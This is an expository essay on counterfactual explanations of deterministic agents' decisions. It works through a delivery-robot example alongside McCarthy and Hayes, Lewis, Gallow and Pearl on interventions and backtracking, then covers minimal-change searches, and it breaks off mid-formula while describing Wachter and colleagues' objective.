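# Counterfactual explanation of decisions made by deterministic agents

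## Deterministic agents and the questions asked about their choices

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a decision by stating that, had some particular thing been different, the decision or its result would have been different too. People explain themselves this way all the time. Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines*, give the example of someone who arrives late and blames a missed bus. The excuse implies that the person would have arrived on time if they had caught the bus.

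Accident investigators, engineers and ordinary users look for the same kind of explanation when a machine has chosen an action. A deterministic agent is convenient to explain because it always does the same thing given the same stored state and input. Anyone who has the program and a record of its state can therefore set up the situation again, change one thing, and watch what the agent does.

### The agent and its environment

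Computer scientists use "agent" broadly, for any entity that they choose to describe by what it perceives and what it does. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe agents at two levels. The agent function maps the whole sequence of percepts so far to an action. The agent program, which produces that behaviour, takes in only the newest percept but keeps an internal state, so whatever still matters from the past sits in memory. For explaining a single decision the program is the handier description, since nobody then has to go back through everything the agent ever perceived. In symbols:

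*action* = *f*(*stored state*, *current input*)

The agent is deterministic if *f* gives exactly one action for each pair of stored state and input, and if that pair also determines the next stored state. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, modelled people and machines as finite automata, in which the present state and the incoming signals determine the next state. The initial states and the inputs over time therefore determine all later behaviour. McCarthy (2000) described a deterministic machine as completely specified, with no random element.

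"Stored state" has to cover a lot for this definition to hold of real software. It includes the agent's memory and settings, its place in the current task, and the seed of any pseudo-random number generator. A clock reading counts as input. If two runs that looked alike end in different actions, then something in the state or the input differed and the record missed it. (Agents that run on language models often repeat themselves only imperfectly, and need separate treatment.)

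An observer can also be uncertain about what a deterministic agent will do. McCarthy's example is a chess program. Someone who has the program and the position can run it on another computer and get the move. A human player who sees only the board may be able to rule out the disastrous moves but still not know which of two others the program will choose. This uncertainty comes from the player's incomplete knowledge of the program, and having a copy to run would remove it.

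A deterministic agent can act in an environment that is not deterministic. For example, a robot can pick the same route every time it has the same data and still arrive at different times because people get in its way. In Russell and Subramanian's scheme, the environment has states, a function that determines the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines what the agent perceives. Their environment is deterministic, but they note that the definitions extend to ones that are not. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines determinism separately for agents and environments, so all four combinations of deterministic and stochastic are possible. It defines a deterministic agent as one that maps each history to an action and a stochastic agent as one that maps each history to a probability distribution over actions, and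 it gives parallel definitions for environments.

It is useful to distinguish an agent's decision, which is the action it selects, from the outcome, which is what then happens in the world. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, use this distinction in a method for questioning decision software after an accident. They divide a program's inputs into variables that come from the environment and variables that hold internal state, and they observe that a program by definition cannot control how its environment changes. They therefore limit their counterfactual questions to what the agent would have decided to try. What it would have brought about also depends on other agents and the surroundings, and they assume no model of either. The distinction also helps with questions about what did happen. If a car rolled into an intersection, it may have chosen to enter,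 or its brakes may have failed.

### A delivery robot

A small example makes it possible to check every answer by hand. A robot must deliver a package within 10 minutes. It can go by a ramp, by a lift or along a corridor. Its knowledge base, the store of statements that its decision rule consults, holds three assertions:

- W: the floor is wet.
- C: the corridor is crowded.
- R: the ramp is open.

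An assertion is a statement in the knowledge base or the input, and it may or may not be true of the world. Here all three are true. The rule has two parts:

- If the knowledge base contains W or C, take the ramp if it also contains R, and otherwise the lift.
- If it contains neither W nor C, take the corridor.

The travel times are properties of the building. The ramp takes 8 minutes and the lift takes 9. The corridor takes 4 minutes, plus 3 if the floor is wet and plus 5 if there is a crowd. On the day in question, the robot takes the ramp and arrives with 2 minutes to spare.

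The rule does not mention travel times, and the robot compares none when it chooses, though whoever wrote the rule may have had them in mind. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2005) distinguishes between systems that go straight from a situation to an action and systems that work out the consequences of several actions and pick the one with the best. The robot is of the first kind. "It took the ramp to save time" might be a fair account of the designer's reasoning, but not of the robot's own decision process. Finding out which kind of explanation is true requires examining how the robot works inside, since watching its behaviour is not enough. McCarthy points out that a noughts-and-crosses program could look up each position in a table and play exactly like one that considers its options.

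### Four questions and what each one needs

McCarthy and Hayes included "What will happen if I do a certain action?" in a list of questions an intelligent program should be able to answer for itself. After an agent acts, people often ask why it took the action, whether it achieved its goal, whether leaving out an assertion would have mattered, and whether another action would have mattered. These four questions require different information, and much confusion comes from answering one with the information needed for another.

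**Why did it take the action?** Answering this requires the decision rule, the state and input at the moment of choice, and a contrast. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) adopts an observation from Hilton, who wrote on how people explain events, that every why-question has an implicit "rather than" in it. Someone who asks why a vehicle drove down road A is asking why it didn't take a different route. The action taken is usually called the *fact*, and the action not taken the *foil*. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, require that the fact and foil concern the same variable or set of variables and exclude each other. In their example, a robot running a memory exercise ends the task after a wrong answer, and a caregiver asks why it did that rather than repeat the sequence. The explanation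 is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence.

The explanation of a choice depends on the foil, the alternative with which the choice is contrasted. The delivery robot took the ramp rather than the lift because its knowledge base contained R. It took the ramp rather than the corridor because its knowledge base contained W or C. R is irrelevant to the second explanation, since without R the robot would have gone to the lift. Both explanations are correct, but they have no assertion in common, so a person who asks "why the ramp?" with one foil in mind and gets the explanation for the other will reasonably feel that the question went unanswered.

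The questioner usually supplies the foil, but *D'BEAST* (2026), a method for explaining a driving agent, takes it from an altered version of the agent that failed from a starting point where the original reached its goal. In either case, the explainer needs the state at the time the agent chose. Love and colleagues' robot saves snapshots of its state and control structure as it runs, because applying a rule to the state five minutes later would explain a different decision.

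**Did it achieve its goal?** Answering this requires no hypotheticals, only a log of what happened and a definite statement of the goal. For the robot, that means a departure time, an arrival time and the 10-minute limit. The log must cover the outcome. Judson and colleagues start from logs of the world as the agent perceived it, which are suitable for explaining a decision but can be misleading about whether it succeeded. If the robot's clock ran slow, it could log 8 minutes for a trip that took 11 and wrongly appear to have met the limit.

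**Would leaving out an assertion have mattered?** Rerunning the agent's rule without the assertion, with the rest of the stored state and input unchanged, is enough to show whether the decision would have changed. The world stays as it was, which is easy to forget because in many textbook cases the fact and its record change together. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whom a lender turns down on an income of $20,000 and would have accepted on $35,000. A lender's program, however, reads only the figure on her application, which is separate from her actual income.

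Rerunning the robot's decision without W leaves C in the knowledge base, so the robot still takes the ramp. The action and the building are unchanged, so the trip still takes 8 minutes and the rerun settles the outcome too. Without R, the robot takes the lift instead. Determining whether the delivery still succeeds also requires the lift's travel time, which is 9 minutes, so the package still arrives in time. Without both W and C, the robot follows the rule and takes the corridor. The floor is still wet and the crowd is still there, so the trip takes 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 minutes and the delivery fails.

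**Would another action have mattered?** Answering this question requires a model of the environment instead of the rule. The robot made only one trip, by the ramp. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that the real world cannot show what would have happened under courses of action nobody took, so someone has to simulate them. The robot's building is simple enough that the list of travel times serves as the model: 9 minutes by the lift and 12 by the corridor. However, the robot could not have selected either route in the state it had, so what it means to suppose that it did needs careful explanation.

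| Question | What one needs | Answer for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it take the ramp? | The decision rule, with the state and input at the time | Its knowledge base contained W or C (so not the corridor) and R (so not the lift) |
| Did it achieve its goal? | The log and the stated goal | Yes: 8 minutes, against a limit of 10 |
| Would omitting an assertion have mattered? | A rerun of the agent; travel times too, if the decision changes | W alone: no. R: lift instead, still in time. W and C: corridor, 12 minutes, too late |
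| Would another action have mattered? | A model of the environment | Lift: no, 9 minutes. Corridor: yes, 12 minutes, too late |

Omitting R changed the decision but not whether the delivery succeeded. Omitting either W or C alone changed nothing, but omitting both made the delivery late. Anyone who omitted the assertions one at a time and checked only whether the delivery was late would conclude that none of the three mattered.

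### Causal models and interventions

The reasoning so far has relied on a sense of what changes along with what. A *structural causal model* makes that explicit. It is a set of variables, each of which has an equation that fixes its value from other variables and from background conditions. For the robot, the background conditions are the contents of the knowledge base and the true state of the building, where the ramp stays open in every case considered here. Three equations do the rest:

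- *route* = ramp, if the knowledge base contains R and at least one of W and C; lift, if it contains W or C but not R; corridor otherwise.
- *minutes* = 8 for the ramp; 9 for the lift; for the corridor 4, plus 3 if the floor is wet, plus 5 if the corridor is crowded.
- *success* = yes if *minutes* is at most 10, and otherwise no.

The decision rule is the equation for *route*. The environment supplies the equation for *minutes*, and the goal supplies the equation for *success*. The contents of the knowledge base appear only in the equation for *route*, while the wet floor and the crowd appear only in the equation for *minutes*. A model that used a single variable, "wet", for both the fact and the assertion could not represent the case in which the floor is wet but the robot lacks W.

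An *intervention* sets a variable to a value by replacing that variable's equation and leaving the others unchanged. Love and colleagues describe it as forcing the value regardless of its normal causes, then working out the consequences. To ask about the corridor, we replace the equation for *route* with "*route* = corridor". The equation for *minutes* then gives 12, and *success* is no. The knowledge base still contains W, C and R, but the calculation no longer uses it.

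Omitting W and C changes the background instead. The equation for *route* stays in force and yields the corridor by itself, and the time is again 12 minutes. If the floor had been dry and the corridor empty, and the knowledge base had therefore lacked both assertions, the robot would have taken the corridor and arrived in 4 minutes. Phrases such as "without the wet floor and the crowd" can mean either case, although the package is late in the first and early in the second.

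*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) stresses that a counterfactual concerns the particular episode that occurred, with its background circumstances held fixed, and not what usually follows an action. Suppose the robot had records of fifty earlier trips down the corridor, nearly all of them under 5 minutes. The rule sends the robot that way only when its knowledge base contains neither W nor C, so if the assertions were accurate, all fifty trips took place on a dry floor with nobody about. Their average measures how long the trip takes in those conditions, so we could learn little from it about this delivery.

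### "Would" and "might"

Many questions describe a range of cases. Following a distinction from philosophy, Judson and colleagues separate questions about what would happen from questions about what might happen. A "would" claim is true if it holds in every counterfactual case under consideration, while a "might" claim is true if it holds in at least one. They exclude the actual case from the range, so what really happened cannot make a "might" claim true or a "would" claim false.

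If exactly one of the robot's three assertions had been missing, its choice would have depended on which one. Without W it takes the ramp, without C it takes the ramp, and without R it takes the lift. So it *might* have taken the lift, but it is false that it *would* have. It would still have delivered in time, because the trips take 8, 8 and 9 minutes, and it would not have taken the corridor. These last two answers change if the range also includes cases with two missing assertions. Because of the case without W and C, the robot might then have taken the corridor and might not have delivered in time.

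A deterministic agent has only one possible decision in a fully specified case, so "would have chosen" and "might have chosen" mean the same thing. The outcome of that decision can still vary if the environment is random. If the size of the crowd varied at random, choosing the corridor could lead to several arrival times, and "would have been late" would no longer mean the same as "might have been late".

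## What it means to suppose that a deterministic agent acted otherwise

By the corridor, the delivery robot's trip would have taken 12 minutes. That answer supposes an action which the robot's own program rules out. Three statements show the conflict:

1. When the knowledge base contains W, C and R, the program outputs "ramp", and the robot carries out whatever the program outputs.
2. On the day in question, the knowledge base contained W, C and R.
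3. On the day in question, the robot took the corridor.

These cannot all be true. The first two describe the actual robot, so supposing the third means giving up part of the first two. The change can be to the stored state, the input, the program, or the link between the program's output and the robot's movement. To distinguish state from input, we assume that W and C reach the knowledge base as reports from a floor sensor and a camera.

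| Change | What it leaves alone | Corridor trip |
|---|---|---|
| Delete W and C from the stored state | Sensor reports, program, link, building | 12 minutes |
| Change the sensor reports by supposing faulty sensors | Program, link, building | 12 minutes |
| Change the sensor reports by supposing a dry floor and an empty corridor | Sensors, program, link | 4 minutes |
| Give the robot another program | Stored state, sensor reports, link, building | 12 minutes |
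| Send "corridor" to the motors although the program outputs "ramp" | Stored state, sensor reports, program, building | 12 minutes |

Supposing that the agent received a different input does not determine the trip time, which also depends on why the sensors reported something else. Supposing that it ran a different program leaves open which program it ran. "Always take the corridor" and "take the corridor whenever the ramp is open" give the same route for this delivery, but they could give different routes on a day when the ramp is closed. This matters if the question is about a whole week of deliveries.

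Sending "corridor" to the motors is an intervention on *route*, but even this intervention must specify where in the program the value changes. If the program stores its selected route before sending it to the motors, the robot will drive down the corridor with "ramp" still in memory, and it may steer wrongly at the next junction. Replacing the value before the program stores it avoids this mismatch.

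The 4-minute answer comes from *backtracking*, which means supposing a different past to make a different action possible. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, gives the example of two people on a high roof with no safety net. One tells the other, "If you were to jump, you would die." The other replies that she has no death wish, so if she were to jump there would be a net. Neither claim seems false. The second speaker backtracks, holding fixed her wish to live, while the first holds fixed the missing net. Gallow calls the first kind of claim a *causal counterfactual*, meaning one that holds fixed whatever the supposed action does not causally influence.

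An investigator who wants to know whether the ramp was a good choice needs the causal reading, which gives the answer of 12 minutes. The backtracking answer, that the floor would have been dry and the corridor empty, is a good one for someone who wants to know what circumstances would have led the robot to choose the corridor.

### Replacing the agent's output

McCarthy and Hayes place the change in the link between the agent and the rest of the system. They wanted a program that could consider several actions, and show that it had these alternatives, without denying that it was a deterministic machine. They represent the world as a system of automata that send each other signals. To find out what one automaton can bring about, they disconnect its outgoing lines and replace its signals with signals from outside the system, while every other automaton continues to follow its own rules. The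 automaton *can* bring about a condition if some sequence of these outside signals eventually puts the system in a state that meets the condition.

Their worked example has three automata, all starting in state 0. The second automaton's state is a running total that grows at each step by the signal from the first plus twice the signal from the third. Without intervention, the first automaton sends a 2 and then only 1s, while the third sends only 0s. The total runs 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so it never equals 1. If we disconnect the first automaton and send a 1 in place of its opening 2, the total is 1 after a single step. The first automaton can therefore put the second in state 1, although it never will. The third automaton can't do this, because the first sends its opening 2 whatever the third sends, and the total never decreases.

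The same procedure gives meaning to "If I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit". McCarthy and Hayes break the connection where the nerves leave the speaker's head, insert the signals for striking the match, and let the system run. Whether the match then lights depends on facts such as whether it was wet.

In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which background facts a sentence like this holds fixed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains why that is hard to say. They can't include every fact that is logically compatible with striking the match, since one of those facts is that the match stayed unlit. Defining them as the facts that would still have held if the match had been struck is circular, because it defines one counterfactual by means of others. Using automata avoids this circularity, though somebody must supply the automata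 first. The state at the moment of the break stays as it was, including the dryness and the oxygen, and the rules determine what happens afterwards.

What an agent can do also depends on where the connection is broken. If McCarthy and Hayes break it at a person's joints, the person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would do it. If they break it at the nerves that drive the muscles, the person can no longer jump over the building but can still ride a unicycle without ever having learned. They also imagine an "organ of will" that passes decisions to the rest of the brain, where the knowledge is. If they break the connection there, someone who does not know the President's private telephone number cannot dial it. If one kept narrowing the notion, an agent could eventually do only what it actually does, and the word "can" would have no use. McCarthy and Hayes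 conclude that there is no single best notion of "can".

On this definition, what an agent can do depends on its position in the system, so any other machine wired to the same motors could do the same things. They admit this is somewhat counter-intuitive. It also means that "the robot could have taken the corridor" does not indicate how close the robot came to choosing it.

Signals from outside the system complicate the definition. If the room number for a delivery arrives by radio, no fixed sequence of movements reaches the right room for every possible number, but a machine that listened to the radio could always reach it. McCarthy and Hayes define one sense of "can" for fixed sequences and another for machines that respond to signals, and say that they do not know which is preferable.

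McCarthy and Hayes also concede that the answers depend on how one divides the world into automata. They imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One divides the room into people, while the other puts all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another, and may therefore reach different conclusions about what caused what. McCarthy and Hayes think the first Martian has the better case, because a head interacts much more closely with its own body than with other heads. They also sketch a counting argument. Few automata split into parts that exchange few signals, so one that does is very unlikely to split this way in a second, really different way. This argument supports the ordinary division into people and furniture, but it helps less inside a piece of software, where a designer may have put a dozen clean interfaces between the sensors and the motors.

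### Agents that compare consequences

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy put the alternatives inside the agent. He used the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. In it, *Result*(*e*, *s*) is the situation that follows if event *e* occurs in situation *s*. A theory of *Result* alone is non-deterministic, because many events could occur in *s* and the theory leaves open which one does. *Occurs*(*e*, *s*) asserts that a particular event does occur. For an actor with two available actions, McCarthy needs two formulas:

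*Occurs*(*Does*(*actor*, *Choose*(*actor*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*)), *s*)

*Choose*(*actor*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if *Prefers*(*actor*, *Result*(*a*₁, *s*), *Result*(*a*₂, *s*)), and otherwise *a*₂

In the first formula, the actor does whatever *Choose* selects. In the second, *Choose* selects the action whose result the actor prefers. The process is deterministic, but it uses a non-deterministic theory to set out the options.

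McCarthy's example is "greedy John". In situation S0, action A1 would leave John with $2 million and action A2 would leave him with $1 million. John prefers any situation in which he is richer, so he does A1.

The example involves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what John would have had if he had done A2. The answer, $1 million, comes from *Result* alone. It does not depend on *Choose*, so it is consistent with the fact that John was always going to do A1. The second question is what would have led John to do A2. Answering it requires changing something that *Choose* uses. For example, *Choose* would have selected A2 if A2 had promised $3 million.

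The first answer has two limits. McCarthy points out that the results an agent computes are approximate situations in its own theory, not full states of the world. If John had misjudged A2, his estimate would still explain his choice, but it would be a poor guide to what A2 would have given him. The agent may also have no estimate for the foil. McCarthy notes that deciding often starts by discarding actions with obviously bad consequences, and if the foil was among those, the agent never weighed it against the action it took.

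The delivery robot does not compute *Result* for any route. A second robot could work out each route's time from its knowledge base and take the quickest. Given W, C and R, it would predict 8 minutes for the ramp, 9 for the lift and 12 for the corridor, and it would take the ramp, as the first robot did. Without C, the second robot would predict 4 + 3 = 7 minutes for the corridor and go that way, while the first would still have W and take the ramp.

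A third robot looks up its route in a table, which its builder made by running the second robot on all eight possible knowledge bases and recording its choices. The two robots choose the same route for every knowledge base, so rerunning them with a different one cannot tell them apart. The third robot is a delivery version of McCarthy's look-up-table player. McCarthy also mentions real programs, built by Ken Thompson, that play chess endgames with five or fewer pieces from tables, without looking ahead. By McCarthy's definition, a program that compares consequences has simple free will, but a program that looks up the same choices in a table does not.

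The question "Why did it take the ramp?" has fewer answers for the third robot than for the second. "Because its knowledge base contained C; without C it would have taken the corridor" is true of both. "Because the ramp was quickest" is true only of the second robot, which takes the lift if we change its stored time for the ramp from 8 minutes to 15 and leave its knowledge base unchanged. The third robot stores no travel times, so there is nothing to change, and it takes the ramp regardless.

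Speed still helps explain how "ramp" got into the table. If the ramp had taken 15 minutes when the builder made the table, the entry would have been "lift". So "because it was quickest" is correct if the counterfactual case starts before the table existed and incorrect if it starts at the moment of choice. An explanation of a trained or compiled agent should therefore include the counterfactual case's starting time.

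One can read a program's code to see which kind of agent it is. For animals, McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape pushes a prize to the left or right, and a row of six baffles deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If an ape that had practised on 32 of them handled the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it could predict the bounces.

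### Changing one coordinate

Breaking an output line is one way to suppose a different action. *A Cartesian Product Theory of Counterfactuals* (McCarthy, 1983) generalises the idea to questions about other features of a situation. Suppose a theory describes a state by three independent numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the actual state is (3, 4, 7). Then "if *x* were 5" refers to the state (5, 4, 7). In general, "if *x*ᵢ were *b*, then *f* would be *c*" means that *f* has the value *c* when the *i*th coordinate is *b* and all the others keep their actual values.

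In McCarthy's example, two ski instructors watch a student fall. One says that the student would have stayed up if he had bent his knees. The other disagrees and blames his weight distribution, but concedes after they watch a video. McCarthy thinks they can agree because they share a theory in which the skier is a stick figure with joints. The theory gives the consequences of each set of movements but does not predict which movements the student will make. Bending the knees is one coordinate in the theory, so the instructors can change it while keeping the slope and the other movements the same.

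Costello and McCarthy (1999), in *Useful Counterfactuals*, named these *cartesian counterfactuals* and valued them because they let a reasoner learn from experiences that it nearly had. Their truth depends on the theory, and in particular on its coordinates. If we describe the robot's delivery by its route, the state of the floor and the state of the corridor, and change only the route, the robot goes down a wet and crowded corridor and takes 12 minutes. Suppose we instead describe the delivery by its route, whether the robot followed its rule, and whether its assertions were accurate, and again change only the route. A robot that followed its rule into the corridor had neither W nor C, and if its assertions were accurate, the floor was dry and the corridor empty, so the trip takes 4 minutes. Both calculations change one coordinate and hold the others fixed, but the second backtracks because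 of the coordinates chosen.

Judea Pearl, whose work underlies structural causal models, pressed this point in the published review discussion of Costello and McCarthy's *Useful Counterfactuals*. He assumed that a counterfactual keeps everything else constant and asked what counts as "everything else". His answer was *mechanisms*, the functions that determine each variable, and he explicitly ruled out propositions and variables. He warned that this answer requires a modeller to give some sentences a special status as mechanisms and to match each mechanism to one variable.

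Pearl described three steps for evaluating a counterfactual and illustrated them with a firing squad:

- **Abduction** uses what happened to infer the background. The prisoner is dead, so the captain gave the order.
- **Action** alters one mechanism. The first rifleman no longer obeys the captain.
- **Prediction** works out the consequences. The prisoner would still be dead.

For the robot, the action step replaces the mechanism that determines the route and keeps the one that determines the travel time, so the resulting travel time is 12 minutes. "The robot followed its rule" means that the route mechanism was working, so it is not a separate fact to hold constant when we replace that mechanism.

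The abduction step matters when the records are incomplete. Suppose an investigator knows that the robot took the ramp and that its assertions were accurate, but has lost the contents of its knowledge base. The investigator can infer that the knowledge base contained R and at least one of W and C. The corridor trip would have taken 7 minutes with only a wet floor, 9 with only a crowd, and 12 with both. The investigator can therefore conclude that the robot might have been late, but not that it would have been.

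Costello and McCarthy replied that their approach differed from structural models mainly in subject matter and presentation, since it dealt with common-sense theories written in logic. They agreed that their theorem connecting the two approaches does not explain where cartesian frames or causal mechanisms come from. They defended their focus on usefulness with the example of a driver who overtakes near the top of a hill and hears afterwards that there would have been a head-on crash if a car had been coming. A driver who believes this learns that passing there is unsafe. They saw no comparable lesson in the firing squad example.

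Another participant, Graham White, asked whether a reasoner may switch to a more convenient vocabulary, and Costello and McCarthy answered yes. White noted that they rule out some changes of coordinates because those changes would alter the counterfactuals. He objected that other changes must be allowed, since otherwise the states in their theory would have no coherent conditions of identity. They replied that they had not looked at conditions of identity. Pearl's proposal is more definite for an agent with a known program, because the program and its interfaces are already a list of mechanisms. For ski slopes, the person who writes the model mostly has to decide what the mechanisms are.

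### Small miracles and different pasts

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) starts from possible worlds rather than a list of mechanisms. A counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the worlds closest to ours where the supposition is true. McCarthy complained in his 1983 note that this gives a robot nothing to compute with. In a largely deterministic world, perhaps the skier who fell could have bent his knees only if he had escaped a childhood car accident, which happened because a mosquito annoyed his father while he was driving. But without the accident, the skier would have worried less, eaten more, and fallen anyway because he was too fat.

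McCarthy's note cites Lewis's 1973 book, but it is Lewis's 1979 paper that offers an answer to the mosquito problem. On this account, the closest world shares our exact past until shortly before the supposed event. Then a *small miracle* occurs, a local violation of our laws, and afterwards the laws hold again. For the robot, one stored bit might flip just before the motors receive their command. The childhood accident, or the wet floor, is unchanged.

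A second miracle could in principle put everything back as it was, but it would have to be enormous, removing every trace of the corridor trip, from the wheel marks to the memories of everyone the robot passed. Lewis used this difference between leaving our history and rejoining it to explain why later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. On his analysis, backtracking counterfactuals are usually false, as Pruss (2002) summarises in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that the analysis fails to deliver this result in many ordinary cases that involve thermodynamically irreversible processes.

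Other philosophers keep the laws intact and let the past vary. Gallow cites Cian Dorr, who holds that if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been different. This is backtracking to the beginning of the universe, but the differences can be microscopic until just before the choice. The floor can therefore still be wet when the robot enters the corridor, so this view can also give 12 minutes, unlike the everyday backtracking that gave 4.

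Gallow's complaint is that both views reject something that seems true. Suppose that the laws are deterministic and that an agent chose action *a*. Four claims are each plausible:

1. If the agent had not chosen *a*, there would have been no violation of the laws.
2. If the agent had not chosen *a*, the initial conditions would have been the same.
3. If the agent had not chosen *a*, something that is actually true would have been false.
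4. If two things would both have been true, so would anything that they jointly necessitate.

In a deterministic world, the initial conditions and unbroken laws together necessitate everything that happens, including the agent's choice of *a*. The first, second and fourth claims therefore imply that everything actually true would still have been true if the agent had not chosen *a*, which contradicts the third claim.

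Giving up the third claim would mean that nothing ever depends on what anyone chooses. Some philosophers who think determinism rules out free choice might welcome that, at least where deliberation is concerned. Gallow replies that explanation would suffer too, because many good scientific explanations rest on how one thing depends on another, whether or not anybody is free. Standard theories accept the fourth claim, so they must reject the first, as Lewis does, or the second, as Dorr does.

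A pair of bets, which Gallow adapts from Arif Ahmed, shows what the rejection can cost. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and never broken, and you must choose a bet:

| | No miracle occurs | A miracle occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

Causal decision theory recommends bet *b*, although bet *a* seems the obvious choice. The theory favors the act that would bring about the best outcome, and on Lewis's view a different choice would have involved a miracle. If you in fact take *a*, you get $10, and *b* would have paid $11. If you in fact take *b*, you get $1, and *a* would have paid nothing. Bet *b* looks better by a dollar either way, so if you follow the theory you collect $1 instead of $10. If the bet is about the initial conditions instead, the same reasoning misleads anyone who lets the past vary. An agent built on McCarthy's formulas would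 make the same mistake if it filled in *Result* this way.

According to Gallow, some philosophers reply by modifying causal decision theory. Others deny that these are genuine decisions, or think the situations are too strange for anyone's judgement about them to be trusted.

Gallow's own solution uses intervention. A causal model of the first bet has one variable for the bet, one for whether a miracle occurs, and one for the winnings. The bet does not influence whether a miracle occurs, so setting the bet to *b* leaves "no miracle" unchanged and gives winnings of $1. A second model, which replaces the miracle variable with one for the initial conditions, gives the corresponding result. The first and second claims on the list are therefore true, and Gallow rejects the fourth.

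The fourth fails because no correct model can contain the choice, the miracle and the initial conditions together. Gallow requires that every combination of the variables' values be possible, but a different choice is impossible given the actual initial conditions and no miracle. The requirement also has independent support. Suppose that a die lands on 5, which is both high and odd. A model that treated "high" and "odd" as separate variables could imply that if the die had not landed high, it would still have landed odd, or that if it had not landed odd, it would still have landed high, and neither seems true.

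Gallow acknowledges that the theory does not settle whether a different choice would have meant that *either* the laws were broken *or* the initial conditions were different. Nor does it settle a third bet, on whether the laws hold *and* the initial conditions are the actual ones, and Gallow is unsure what one ought to do there. Even if each half of that statement is outside your control, the whole may still be within it. Gallow illustrates this with an unflipped coin, an example from McKay and Johnson. You cannot choose to make it land heads or choose to make it land tails, so "it does not land heads" and "it does not land tails" are each outside your control. But you can make the conjunction of the two false by flipping the coin.

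An intervention resembles a small miracle, since the robot's normal rule fails at exactly one point, but the two differ in what they assume. Lewis describes a whole world in which the laws fail somewhere, while an intervention specifies only what follows from the corridor command and leaves out how the command came about. An engineer could issue the command by remote control without breaking any law of nature, and the past would then differ by whatever led the engineer to do so. Leaving out the cause of the command does no harm unless that cause also affects the result in some other way. If the engineer walks ahead and clears the crowd, the trip takes 7 minutes, but the difference made by clearing the crowd is not an effect of choosing the corridor. Methods that prove answers from an agent's program prevent a related error with a formal condition that rules out backtracking.

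A small version of Gallow's puzzle arises for the robot. If it had taken the corridor, its knowledge base and program would have been the same, and it would still have done what the program outputs. Each of these claims sounds right on its own, but they can't all be true of a robot that took the corridor. An explanation that reports the 12 minutes should therefore also specify whether the supposition changes the knowledge base, the program, or the link between the program's output and the robot's action, especially if the next question is about what the robot would have done at the following junction.

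## Searching for the smallest change that alters the decision

If the delivery robot's program and motors stay the same, only a different stored state or input can make it choose another route. Many such differences would change the route, but some include more than is necessary. The robot would take the corridor if its knowledge base were empty, but it would also do so if only W and C were missing, so removing R is unnecessary. Explainers therefore usually look for the smallest change that alters the decision. Every part of such a change is necessary, because otherwise a smaller one would have worked.

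### Setting up the search

Before computing anything, someone has to choose a target, a list of features that may change, and a measure of distance.

The search can target either a particular foil or any action other than the one the agent took. If a technician asks why the robot took the ramp rather than the corridor, only knowledge bases that would make it take the corridor count. Those that would make it take the lift also count if any other action is acceptable.

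The list of changeable features depends on who is asking. A programmer checking the rule may want to vary all three assertions. A building manager who never closes the ramp may want to keep R fixed, and then the search can only find the removal of both W and C.

The distance puts a price on each change, and the search looks for the cheapest change that reaches the target. *STACHE* (2025), a method for explaining the decisions of trained agents, defines the result in symbols. Let π(*s*) be the action that the agent takes in state *s*, *s*₀ the actual state, and *d* the distance. A minimal counterfactual state *s*\* is then

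*s*\* ∈ argmin { *d*(*s*′, *s*₀) : π(*s*′) ≠ π(*s*₀) }

Of the states in which the agent acts differently, *s*\* is the closest to the actual one. Several states can tie, so the definition allows a set of them. If the questioner names a foil *a*′, the condition becomes π(*s*′) = *a*′.

The robot has only eight possible knowledge bases, so we can try all seven alternatives to the actual one:

| Assertions dropped | Route | Cost if each assertion costs 1 | Cost if R costs 3 and W and C cost 1 each |
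|---|---|---|---|
| W | Ramp | 1 | 1 |
| C | Ramp | 1 | 1 |
| R | Lift | 1 | 3 |
| W and C | Corridor | 2 | 2 |
| W and R | Lift | 2 | 4 |
| C and R | Lift | 2 | 4 |
| W, C and R | Corridor | 3 | 5 |

If all assertions have equal weight, the smallest change that alters the route is to drop R, and the explanation is that without R the robot would have taken the lift. If R has a weight of 3, dropping W and C is the smaller change, and the explanation is that without those two assertions the robot would have taken the corridor. Both explanations are true of the same robot and rule, and the distance measure determines which one the questioner gets. The explanation switches once R's weight exceeds the combined weight of W and C, and the two changes tie when those weights are equal.

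When the question names a foil, the answer for the robot no longer depends on the weights given to the changes. Every knowledge base that leads to the corridor lacks both W and C, so dropping just those two is the smallest change that leads there, whatever the weights, as long as they are positive. In an agent with more features, different changes can lead to the same foil, and then the weights matter again. Methods that reason from the program can list contrastive sets, such as {R} and {W, C} here, without using a distance.

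*STACHE* pairs the minimal change with a *robustness region*, the surrounding part of the state space in which the action stays the same. If we treat knowledge bases that differ by one assertion as neighbours, the robot's region contains three knowledge bases: the actual one, the one without W, and the one without C.

### An objective for larger models

Trying every alternative is impossible when a model has hundreds of features that vary continuously. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into the kind of optimisation problem that already trains neural networks. They were writing about automated decisions on people, such as loan applications, and wanted explanations that a lender could give without disclosing how its model works. Their objective is

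argmin over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*ᵥᵥ(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

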